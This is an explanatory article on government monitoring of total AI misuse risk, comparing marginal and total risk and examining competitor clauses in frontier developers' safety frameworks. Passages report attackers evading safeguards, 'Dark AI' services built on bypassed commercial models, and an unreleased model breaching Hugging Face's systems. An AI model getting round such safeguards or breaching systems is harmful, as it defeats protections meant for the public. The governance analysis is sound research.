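# Government monitoring of total AI risk when competition erodes safety standards

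## Marginal risk, total risk and the case for watching the total

Government monitoring of total AI risk is a proposal for a regulator or an independent body to estimate the combined danger from all advanced AI models. That body or a government would intervene if the danger grew too high. The proposal responds to a common practice among AI companies of judging a new model by how much it adds to the existing danger, sometimes using a competitor's product as the baseline. The total can grow even when each model adds only a little. The discussion mostly concerns misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to cause harm, for example by getting its help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Accidents and harm from a model acting on its own are peripheral to it.

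### Developers, safeguards and thresholds

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level of the time. They use safeguards, which are measures that make a model harder to misuse or steal. Safeguards include training a model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering what users type, checking who holds an account, and securing the files that make up the model.

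Many developers have also published a safety framework, a policy on how the company tests for severe risks and which safeguards it will apply. Anthropic and OpenAI issued early versions in late 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen developers promised to publish one. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts twelve companies that published or updated a framework during 2025. Most of this remains voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn parts of it into law.

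The core of a framework is a set of conditional promises. The company sets a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which it must strengthen its safeguards. Typically, it promises to tighten security, restrict access and monitor use in real time if a model can give novices meaningful help in making and using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a further judgement about whether the safeguards have reduced the risk enough to release a model that has crossed the threshold. That judgement requires a standard of comparison, and companies do not agree on one.

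Some developers release open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) explains that the developer can then no longer see who uses the model, spot patterns of abuse or trace a misuse to its source. Users can also remove the safeguards by training the model further, and the developer can't withdraw the release because copies remain on other people's machines. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent tests, so an estimate of total risk that left out open-weight models would miss a large part of it.

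### Absolute, marginal and total risk

Absolute risk is all the risk that a model poses, without subtracting a baseline. Marginal risk is the risk that a model or a decision adds to a stated baseline, such as a world without AI, the models of some past year, or a competitor's current model. Total risk is the combined risk from all developers' models, including how the models substitute for or add to one another.

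To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose that 1,000 people each attempt the same kind of attack. Without AI, 10 would succeed. With help from the models of 2023, 12 would succeed. With the best model that a competitor now sells, 30 would succeed, and with the model that a company is about to release, 31 would.

| Baseline | Successes at the baseline | Successes with the new model | Marginal risk |
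|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10 | 31 | 21 |
| The models of 2023 | 12 | 31 | 19 |
| A competitor's current model | 30 | 31 | 1 |

The absolute risk is 31 in 1,000 in every row. The example holds fixed the number of people who try and the harm each success does, but a real estimate would have to cover both. Two companies can truthfully report 21 and 1 for the same model, but a figure of 1 makes the release look harmless.

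Total risk is harder to measure. Adding 30 and 31 would overstate it, because most attackers would use one model or the other, and both counts include the 10 who need no AI. The total may still exceed 31, because some attackers could use each model for the step it handles better. Perhaps 33 would then succeed, but testing each model separately would not reveal that number.

Real assessments use all of these baselines and more. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the London research organisation the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), lists human performance on a task, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. How risky a release looks can depend on which baseline is used. When OpenAI was deciding whether to publish its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, *Estimating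 Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) found that the model's dangerous abilities were weaker overall than those of OpenAI's closed model o3, but level with or slightly above those of existing open-weight models in biology.

Outsiders cannot always tell which comparison a company is making. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a review of developers' frameworks, separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as a world with only 2023 technology, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. The review found that developers do not consistently state which they use. In the invented example, the marginal risk is 19 against the pre-AI baseline and 1 against the post-AI baseline.

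### Why companies measure the margin

The simplest reason developers assess marginal risk is that they can estimate it. To state an absolute risk, they would need the probability of a catastrophe, and Williams and colleagues point out that catastrophes are rare, depend heavily on circumstances and leave little evidence to work from. Some older industries do set limits on absolute risk. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour, and the British nuclear industry treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites both figures to show what AI lacks. Nuclear engineers can often draw on long records of how frequently components fail, but nobody has a comparable record for attackers who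 use AI.

Comparing the risk of two models requires much less information than estimating total risk. A developer can give both models the same test questions and compare their scores without knowing how likely an attack is. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) applies the same reasoning beyond frontier models, to any AI system that replaces an existing process: even if the true outcomes come late, are too expensive to establish or stay unknown, an organisation can still assess whether the new system is riskier than the process it replaces.

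Marginal risk also measures what a release changes, which is usually what the person deciding on it wants to know. If a search engine would have served an attacker just as well, withholding the model deprives ordinary users and prevents no attack. For this reason, the Frontier Model Forum lists heightened marginal risk among the criteria for including a danger in a safety framework. Williams and colleagues criticize comparisons with competitors but still call the general approach sensible.

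One precedent for comparing risks is GAMAB, a principle in European transport regulation whose name comes from the French for "globally at least as good". It requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. An AI developer who accepts a small increase in risk over the latest rival model is following a looser rule, because the next developer can measure its own increase from that higher level. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

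A fixed baseline, such as the world in 2023, would stop the starting point from moving, but developers have reasons to resist one. The Frontier Model Forum argues that a company with a fixed standard could fall behind if others proceed with weaker safeguards, and might be unable to maintain the standard without industry-wide rules. It also argues that threats change over time for reasons unrelated to AI. Some critics reject the concept of marginal risk altogether. *marginal risk is bs*, a LessWrong post, prompted a discussion of how the concept "justifies unacceptable risk-taking".

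### How a gradual rise could go unnoticed

Suppose that twenty more models follow the one in the example, and that each lets one more attacker in 1,000 succeed than the best model before it. Each developer accurately reports a marginal risk of 1 in 1,000. After the twentieth model, 51 attackers in 1,000 succeed, compared with 12 with the models of 2023.

In June 2025 the Frontier Model Forum called this pattern "risk creep" and noted that one irresponsible developer could move the baseline for everyone by releasing a risky model. However, its suggestions were only for the industry. It proposed that companies harmonise their practices more and share more information about safeguards.

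The idea of a monitor comes from an October 2025 GovAI brief by Williams and colleagues about companies that lower their safeguards because a competitor's are weaker. Each company might reasonably judge its own contribution to risk small, while the cumulative effect across the industry could be substantial. Williams and colleagues compared this to the proverbial frog that does not notice the water heating. They thought this plausible, "especially without a regulator or other body monitoring the total level of risk". They did not specify an agency, measurements or powers for such a body, and they left possible policy responses to later work.

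Others have since raised the same worry. Bengio and colleagues warn that successive releases can together substantially increase total risk even if the marginal risk of each appears acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues consider it an open problem to describe AI risk in a way that is comparable between companies and captures how risk accumulates across all of them. There is less agreement on who should respond. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers themselves be ready to reduce aggregate risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

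The proposal closest to GovAI's idea draws on banking supervision. Before the financial crisis of 2008, supervisors were much better at examining single banks than at noticing that many banks were building up the same exposures. Reforms after the crisis added "macro-prudential" tools, which deal with risks across the whole sector. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, argues that AI governance is still at the earlier stage, with tests and policies for individual models and few tools for risks that build up across companies. Mehta proposes that developers report to a government clearinghouse in a standard format, and that safety requirements tighten when capabilities surge across the sector. The scheme is a worked-out design for an institution that monitors total risk, but it covers models that companies use internally, before or instead of public release, so it would need to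 be extended to track most misuse by outsiders.

### The argument for a monitor

GovAI's brief leaves much of the argument implicit. Spelled out, it has five premises:

1. Some developers tie their safeguards to those of their competitors.
2. Steps that each look small can raise total risk.
3. No single developer can see or correct the sum.
4. A body with sight of all developers could observe total risk well enough to act.
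5. That body, or a government it informs, has means of lowering total risk.

If all five hold, there is a case for setting up such a body and for someone to act on what it finds.

The argument starts from company policy because of competitor clauses, the passages that make a company's safeguards depend on what other developers do. These clauses can make one company's weakly guarded model a reason for companies with stronger safeguards to relax them.

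Total risk can then rise in two ways. New models may be slightly more capable than the old ones, as in the example of the twenty releases, even if nobody weakens a safeguard. Or capabilities may stay the same while companies remove protections one at a time. GovAI's brief is about protections, while the Frontier Model Forum's term "risk creep" covers any small increase in risk. To watch for both, a monitor would need tests of what models can do and separate tests of how well their safeguards hold.

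Developers struggle to manage total risk partly because they lack information. A company knows more about its own safeguards and users than about a competitor's, and Williams and colleagues doubt that companies have what they would need to verify that a rival's protections are weaker. The developer of an open-weight model can't even track all of that model's users. Better information would not be enough, however, because each developer controls only its own part of the total. It could keep strict safeguards and lose customers to a laxer rival while barely reducing an attacker's options.

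A public body might have better information, since it could require or invite every developer to report in the same form and then compare the answers. At present, though, Bengio and colleagues find that policymakers have limited access to information about how developers test for and monitor emerging risks. Knowing total risk "well enough to act" could simply mean telling whether it is steady or rising in time to respond, which does not require a precise figure.

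Under this proposal, the government would need ways to lower the total risk as well as measure it. It might issue orders to individual companies, set a safeguard floor (a minimum level of safeguards that every developer above a given capability must meet), or help developers agree to slow down together. Timing matters with open-weight models because a government cannot recall a model once it is released, though it can stop later releases.

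The case for watching total risk depends on some premises more than others. If no developer ever used its competitor clause, total risk could still rise gradually through new capabilities, so the case would be weaker but would still hold. If total risk could not be observed, a government might still impose a safeguard floor, which doesn't require a running estimate of the total. But if a government could see total risk rising and had no way to reverse it, the monitor could do little except warn.

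## Safety policies that depend on what competitors do

The case for a monitor assumes that some developers tie their safeguards to those of competitors, which anyone can check in the companies' published policies. In October 2025, Williams and colleagues counted thirteen organisations with a safety framework and found that at least six (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) compare their own models with competitors', openly or by implication. Some of these comparison clauses let a company drop a safeguard it has promised, while under others the safeguard is never required, which is harder for outsiders to notice.

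### Anthropic's exception before 2026

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The policy made a narrow exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a "clearly bad actor" scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent unless someone stopped it, and AI would help to do so. Even then, Anthropic would loosen its restrictions only in consultation with governments.

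The October 2024 version widened the exception considerably. Anthropic could now lower its own requirements if another developer had crossed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. The exception no longer required a bad actor or an imminent catastrophe. The rationale was that Anthropic's models would add only a small amount of risk in that situation. In return, Anthropic would acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI, including from its own models, and press the US government to regulate. It no longer had to consult governments before acting, as the 2023 text had required.

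The May 2025 revision kept this wording. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by GovAI researchers Williams and Freund, calls it an "escape clause" and notes that it sat in a footnote. In principle, the clause made every commitment in the policy conditional, though many readers took the promise to pause as binding.

### OpenAI's five conditions

OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, had no competitor clause. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, has one under the heading "Marginal risk". It applies when another frontier developer develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability, without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. High and Critical are OpenAI's two capability thresholds. A model at High significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and a model at Critical opens a new kind of route. OpenAI reasons that a weakly guarded rival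 at either level would raise the baseline risk in the world and limit how far its own safeguards could reduce it. It may then adjust the safeguards it requires in that area of capability, on five conditions:

1. It has rigorously confirmed that a competitor has done this.
2. It judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
3. It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
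4. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.
5. It shares information to support that claim.

These are stricter than anything in Anthropic's 2024 clause, but two of them are looser than they look. The second is a judgement about total risk, which OpenAI makes itself without defining "meaningfully". The fourth sets a minimum that depends on the competitor's safeguards, so if a rival had almost none, it would let OpenAI weaken its own a great deal. The trigger is also broad. OpenAI's plain-language summary, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, describes a rival that "releases" a high-risk system, but the framework itself also covers a system that a rival has developed and not released. Outsiders would usually know much less about such a system.

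Competitors can also affect how OpenAI judges its own safeguards. Before OpenAI deploys a model at the High level or above, an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient. The committee considers, among other things, the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds and any public evidence of how those companies guard them. The five conditions do not apply to this judgement, so a weakly guarded rival model could affect what the committee regards as sufficient without OpenAI announcing any adjustment. OpenAI does promise to publish its reasoning for major deployments, with redactions where necessary.

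In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. In it, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds safeguards, with no exception for what competitors do. For chemical and biological weapons, the framework compares the help a model gives novices with a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021. However, OpenAI (2026) said the older Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

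In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting that older framework after an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and after another model, Astra, showed signs of reaching the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI did not mention the competitor clause in its announcement. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) still used the High and Critical levels, and the April 2025 clause appears to remain in force.

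### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, did not mention competitors' safeguards. In February 2025 the company wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether organisations across the field adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September 2025 but kept a narrower provision that it may adjust its recommended security levels if a model's capabilities are not meaningfully different from those of publicly available models with weaker security. A thief gains little by stealing one company's model if an equivalent is easier to get elsewhere. DeepMind also argues more generally that certain safeguards reduce risk for society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection.

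According to Williams and colleagues, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears to allow companies to judge their security against that of open models, but it is less clear whether they may do the same for other safeguards.

Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, which all published their first frameworks in February 2025, make the comparison earlier, when they decide how dangerous a model is. Meta's critical threshold applies only if a threat scenario would not occur without "this particular model". Read literally, this would let two equally dangerous models both stay below the threshold, because an attacker denied one could use the other. Williams and colleagues find it unclear how Meta applies the definition. Microsoft considers how much a model adds to the tools already available, including open-weight models. Amazon asks whether a model gives material help beyond public research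 and existing tools such as internet search. The term "existing tools" might include other companies' AI models, but Amazon does not say whether it does.

None of these three companies would need to invoke an exception. As publicly available models improve, a new model with the same abilities counts as adding less risk, so the stronger safeguards are never required. A monitor that waited for companies to announce a policy change would miss this.

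### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), removing language that had implied it would pause if it could not keep risks at an acceptable level. According to Williams and Freund, Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledged this as the biggest change. The new version has two columns instead of one set of promises. One lists what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors, and the other lists what it recommends for the whole industry but will not commit to alone.

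For some dangers, Anthropic's own plan differs little from what it recommends for the whole industry. If a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic will keep at least its existing protections, which include filters that block dangerous exchanges, access controls and security measures. It expects these to meet the industry-wide standard. The plan and the recommendation differ more for models that could help well-supported teams make novel weapons with effects far beyond those of COVID-19. For these models, Anthropic plans to extend protections of the existing strength to more uses and to share threat information with policymakers, but it recommends that safeguards across the industry hold even against well-resourced attackers. That would probably require security roughly at Level 4 on a scale from the research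 organisation RAND, a level meant to stop states from stealing a model.

Williams and Freund point out that this reverses the starting position. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with a high level of future safeguards and could lower it if competitors did not match it. Under the new one, it starts with a lower level and raises it if competitors raise theirs or if Anthropic has a clear lead.

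### The companies' case

Anthropic's reasoning, like the argument for a monitor, starts from the point that no developer can control total risk alone. If a careful developer stops until its safeguards are ready while the others carry on with weak ones, the pause removes only the careful developer's share of the risk. That developer also falls behind, losing the ability to do safety research on the most capable models and much of its influence on how others behave. The developers with the weakest protections then set the pace, and the world could end up less safe than if the careful developer had kept going.

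Anthropic (2026) added some practical reasons in a post announcing the change. It had hoped that crossing a capability threshold would produce evidence strong enough to persuade other companies and governments to act. But once its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, Anthropic could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, and the tests were too weak to show that it was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Federal action on AI safety was also slow. Finally, some safeguards in the old policy may be impossible for any company to achieve alone. RAND considers its highest security standard "currently not possible" and expects that reaching it will require help from national security agencies.

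The old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. A company may be more willing to say openly that a model is dangerous if it doesn't have to stop work as a result.

This is a serious argument, and Williams and Freund agree that the collective-action problem is real. But it holds only if competitors are close behind and would carry on regardless, and if attackers could get the same help elsewhere, which is often doubtful. A developer with a long lead cannot use it, and Anthropic accepts this in the commitments described below. A lone pause might also do more than remove one company's models. Williams and Freund think it would be a credible signal that the company took the risks seriously, and that it might have prompted others to address the collective problem.

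In August 2026, OpenAI showed on a small scale that a frontier developer can slow down alone, at least for a while. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, one stage of training, for models the company intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. This does not settle the matter, because OpenAI was mainly concerned about how its own models behaved during development, and a few weeks is much shorter than the open-ended stop that Anthropic fears.

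Another difficulty is that every developer can make the same argument by pointing at the others. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's operator can truthfully say that the worker would have become ill without its mine. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold all five operators liable, and the same doctrine might in principle apply to AI companies whose models contribute to a single harm. A company that had recognised a risk and later weakened its safeguards would find it especially hard to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

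### How Anthropic's policy treats total risk

Anthropic has since revised the new policy several times. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect from 8 July 2026, requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers all of its public models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than earlier reports described. For each threat, Anthropic must analyse the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards, and it must explain whether the benefits justify the risks. It also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model's marginal contribution is small. In the invented example from the previous section, Anthropic would have to report the 31 as well as the 1 additional attacker in 1,000.

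More duties apply if Anthropic concludes that AI systems like its own are imposing a high absolute risk across the industry, and if it justifies going ahead partly on marginal risk. The report must then set out:

- what Anthropic knows about how its current and future capabilities and safeguards compare with those of competitors;
- how those comparisons affected its assessment of the risk;
- any benefits of keeping its existing models available or of advancing the frontier;
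- what it has done to raise public awareness and encourage regulation.

A Risk Report normally needs approval from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the report also needs explicit approval from the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors.

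These rules come closer to a check on total risk than any of the other companies' clauses. But they depend on Anthropic's own view of the industry, and the policy sets no method or numerical limit for deciding that industry-wide risk is "high". If Anthropic judged the total risk to be moderate, the extra duties would not apply. Relying on marginal risk also does not by itself trigger outside review, which is required only when a report with significant redactions covers a "highly capable" model or when the Trust asks for it.

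The reports also omit some of the misuse that a monitor would want to count. Williams and Freund note that version 3.0 dropped nuclear and radiological risks and references to cyber operations. Version 3.4 still has no separate category for cyberattacks by users among the threats that every report must cover. This gap is considerable because OpenAI has since rated a model Critical for that danger.

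Appendix A of the policy contains Anthropic's remaining competitor clauses. All three describe situations in which the company would do more.

| Situation | Evidence Anthropic needs | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| It is in the lead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, when Anthropic has one or is about to | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay as needed while it has a significant lead |
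| Competitors have strong safeguards | Strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make such an argument | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay as needed until it does |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is a significant improvement and would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the competitor | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

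A model counts as "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include the automation of research. Until a model meets this standard, only the third commitment applies. Even afterwards, the first two leave a large gap. If several companies have highly capable models and one of them is careless, then Anthropic is not in the lead and its competitors do not all have strong safeguards, so it has made no promise to delay. Total risk would probably be highest in that situation. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it might also pause in other circumstances, and version 3.4 words this as "strongly consider", which leaves the decision with the company.

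Anthropic does not regard this as a good permanent arrangement. It writes that the best way to implement its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all relevant frontier developers. These third parties would decide which developers must submit a risk analysis and whether each analysis is adequate. In the meantime, auditors or standards bodies might do this voluntarily. Such a body would do most of a monitor's work, but it would also have to add up the risk across companies in addition to judging each one.

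### GovAI's verdict on version 3.0

Williams and Freund first reacted rather negatively to version 3.0, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause. They think this makes the company more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have drawn scrutiny from the public and possibly regulators. A Risk Report that calls the risk unacceptable but justifies the release will not have the same effect. They are less worried than some other critics, partly because they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause.

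On closer reading they became more positive. They saw three options for Anthropic: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it but use the escape clause, or drop it and explain why. They prefer the third, and they think the second would have tempted the company to understate its marginal risk. They also value the Risk Reports, particularly the coverage of internal models, and the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a new public list of safety goals.

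Williams and Freund's remaining objections are mostly about accountability. Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact. They say it could have made more promises that do not depend on anyone else, such as a minimum level of investment in its safety goals, or board approval before it deploys a model above a certain capability. They also argue that if regulation is the only solution to the collective-action problem, as Anthropic's own reasoning implies, the company should campaign harder for it. They worry that other companies will cite the change as an excuse to weaken their commitments without adopting the new reports. They leave open whether the rewrite will do more good than harm, since that depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how competitors respond.

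### Which way the clauses push

Two clauses permit lower safeguards: OpenAI's of April 2025 and DeepMind's of September 2025, which applies to security. Anthropic's policy also had such an exception until February 2026. There is little sign so far that companies have used this permission. Anthropic's changelog for 2023 to July 2026 records no use of the old exception, and the company wrote in the July version that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". OpenAI would have to announce an adjustment, but its announcements in August and September 2026 were in the direction of stronger safeguards, which it required in *Path to Astra* after rating that model Critical for cybersecurity. The passages that Williams and colleagues quote from the other four companies don't require a similar announcement, so silence from those companies is weaker evidence that they haven't lowered their safeguards.

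A company can also relax a safeguard without referring to competitors. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed one of its security standards to exclude sophisticated insiders. It argued that the relevant threats depended on many people getting access to an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the safeguards than through theft. Eight days later it announced that it was applying the standard to a new model. The reasoning may well have been sound, but a monitor that looked only for uses of competitor clauses would have missed the change.

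Other clauses only let a company hold back from adding stronger safeguards. Anthropic's industry-wide recommendations now work this way, as did DeepMind's sentence of February 2025. The comparisons that Meta, Microsoft and possibly Amazon make with other models can have the same effect. Only Anthropic's Appendix A raises safeguards, and its two strongest commitments apply only at a level of capability well beyond that needed to help someone build a weapon. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than a careless rival limits how far it may lower its safeguards but gives it no reason to strengthen them.

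Companies have therefore reserved the right to do what the premise describes, but it is much less clear that they have done it. The 2026 rewrite also changes what a monitor would have to look for. A monitor can detect a lowered safeguard by comparing a company's safeguards before and after the change. If the company instead withholds a new safeguard, its existing ones stay the same while its models become more capable, and the only sign is a widening gap between safeguards and capabilities.

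## When one more weakly guarded model raises misuse risk

Suppose a company lowers a safeguard because a rival has released an equally capable model with weaker protection. OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's old exception rest on the idea that anyone the company turns away can use the rival's model instead, so the company's safeguards inconvenience attackers without stopping them.

For misuse, Williams and colleagues list three conditions that this reasoning needs, assuming the two models really are equally capable:

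1. Attackers know about the weakly guarded model.
2. They can switch to it with little trouble.
3. They gain nothing from using the two models together.

They consider the first two questionable and the third unlikely to hold, and say the list may be incomplete. The first two are also matters of degree. Some attackers will find the weaker model and switch to it, and the added risk depends on how many do.

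### An example with two models

In an example with invented numbers, 1,000 people want to carry out the same attack. 700 use only model A, which has strong safeguards, and 1% of them succeed. The other 300 use model B, which is equally capable but weakly guarded, and 10% of them succeed. The expected number of successes is 7 + 30 = 37. If A's maker lowers A's safeguards to B's level, 10% of all 1,000 people succeed, for a total of 100. The change adds 63 expected successes, even though everyone could already use B.

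But perhaps all 700 of A's users would have gone to B as soon as A refused to help them. In that case 100 people succeed before the change and 100 after it, and the company is right that its decision made no difference.

Some, but not all, of A's users would probably switch to B if A refused them. Let s be the share who would. Before the change, 37 + 63s attackers succeed. Afterwards 100 do, so lowering A's safeguards adds 63(1 − s) successful attackers.

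| Share of A's users who would switch | Successes before | Successes after | Added by the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37 | 100 | 63 |
| 50% | 68.5 | 100 | 31.5 |
| 90% | 93.7 | 100 | 6.3 |
| 100% | 100 | 100 | 0 |

An extra 6.3 successes might be tolerable for spam but would be disastrous for a biological weapon, so a monitor would need to estimate the switching share separately for each kind of attack. According to Williams and colleagues, as of October 2025 the companies had not explained in their frameworks how they would establish that lowering a safeguard leaves total risk unchanged.

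OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival would not help much here. If A's maker weakened its safeguards until 9% of A's users succeeded, and nobody switched models, the total would rise from 37 to 93 even though A would still be safer than B.

The example may overstate the added misuse because people who don't switch models are probably less skilled than those who do, and so may benefit less from a weakly guarded model. If half of A's users don't switch, and only 2% of them would succeed after A lowers its safeguards, the change adds 3.5 successes instead of 31.5. But the example may also understate the added misuse, because it fixes the number of attackers at 1,000. If A's weaker safeguards attract 200 people who would not otherwise have tried, and 10% of them succeed, the total rises by 20 even if everyone in the original group would have switched.

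### Finding and reaching the weaker model

Cybercrime forums provide some of the best evidence on what attackers know and use. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) analysed almost 98,000 forum threads about AI from November 2022 to December 2025, read about 3,200 of them closely, and later added a sample running to July 2026. Many forum users reported that the Chinese model DeepSeek had lighter safeguards than American models, so news of a weakly guarded model does spread. But mainstream products still accounted for most of the adoption, and ChatGPT was the most discussed of the six products the researchers searched for by name.

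Attackers can also be wrong about which models are weakly guarded. Sellers on the forums advertised "Dark AI" services as chatbots without restrictions, but buyers often found them of little use. Google found that Xanthorox, which its sellers presented as an independent model, relied on commercial models whose safeguards they had bypassed. A service like this gets worse when the makers of those commercial models improve their safeguards.

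A company that uses its competitor clause might draw attention to the more weakly guarded model. The public announcement that OpenAI's clause requires would help regulators, but it would also alert attackers to that model.

Some attackers do switch between AI models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) described a growing number of cases in which threat actors appeared to use several models, and its 2026 report of the same name included another operation that used more than one. According to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025), OpenAI confirmed that it had previously disrupted an actor that Anthropic had recently flagged.

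Moving from an ordinary chatbot to an open-weight model is harder. Forum users in the study by Hughes and colleagues complained that models they could run offline were much worse and slower, and needed a lot of computing power. This may be why some attackers persist with guarded models. In September 2026 Anthropic (2026) reported that sophisticated actors continuously tested its safeguards, which they would have little reason to do if an equally good, less guarded model were easy to get. But this may only mean that the alternatives are less capable, in which case the argument doesn't apply, because it holds only for equally capable models.

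Attackers don't always use the most capable model. *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the misuse in Anthropic's report involved the company's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and that only one case involved its Fable or Mythos classes. Price, access, stronger safeguards on Fable and Mythos, or a failure to detect other cases of their misuse could explain this.

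None of these sources gives the switching share. In another analysis, Anthropic examined 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, but that sample includes only people who chose Claude and got caught. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that more sophisticated attackers may use open-source models or other providers to avoid Anthropic's monitoring. A company can't normally see where a user goes after a ban, so it doesn't know whether the ban stopped an attack or moved it elsewhere.

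The forum study gives some reason to think that the share is well below 100% for low-level criminals. From late 2024, users had trouble finding ways around the mainstream models' safeguards, and the methods they found usually worked for only a few days or a week. Hughes and colleagues conclude that even safeguards that are fairly easy to get around add enough friction and cost to hinder large-scale misuse. However, they found that novices got little out of AI for cybercrime, with or without safeguards, so the gap between 1% and 10% in the example may be too wide for this group. They did not study organised crime groups or states. Someone prepared to spend months on a biological weapon would presumably also spend a few days looking for a better model.

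### The flood of images from Grok

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women and children in real photographs. This was close to a natural test of the companies' claim, because weakly guarded alternatives were already plentiful. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) identified 181 websites that make such images and together draw over 40 million unique visitors a month. Some charged as little as a dollar per image. The sites were also easy to find, since a quarter of the visits to the ten largest came from ordinary search results.

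Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before, although by that reasoning it should have added little. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) conservatively estimated in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that 41% of the 4.4 million, or 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women. On 8 January X restricted image creation through Grok's public account to paying users, and the number of images fell significantly.

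TechSpot reported an even starker comparison by the researcher Genevieve Oh, who counted about 6,700 such images an hour from Grok over one day, against an average of 79 an hour on the other top sites. The figure for the other sites can't include most of what the nudify sites produce, because 79 an hour is about 57,000 images a month, far too few for 40 million visitors.

It is hard to say how much of the surge was due to weak safeguards. Musk had drawn attention to the feature by posting an image of himself in a bikini. Grok also published its images on X, which gave harassers an audience that a private website doesn't offer. Many requests were for bikinis rather than nudity, and nobody measured how many of these users would otherwise have gone to a nudify site. After X tightened the rules for the public account, Grok's app and website still let people make sexual content in private, so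 some of the activity may have moved there.

Still, most of these complications arise because Grok is famous and easy to use, which is also true of the leading chatbots. The surge suggests that a weakly guarded model can attract new offenders as well as divert existing ones, at least when the misuse takes a few seconds and no planning. The companies' claim therefore requires a condition missing from Williams and colleagues' three, that lowering a safeguard doesn't bring in people who would never have looked for the alternative.

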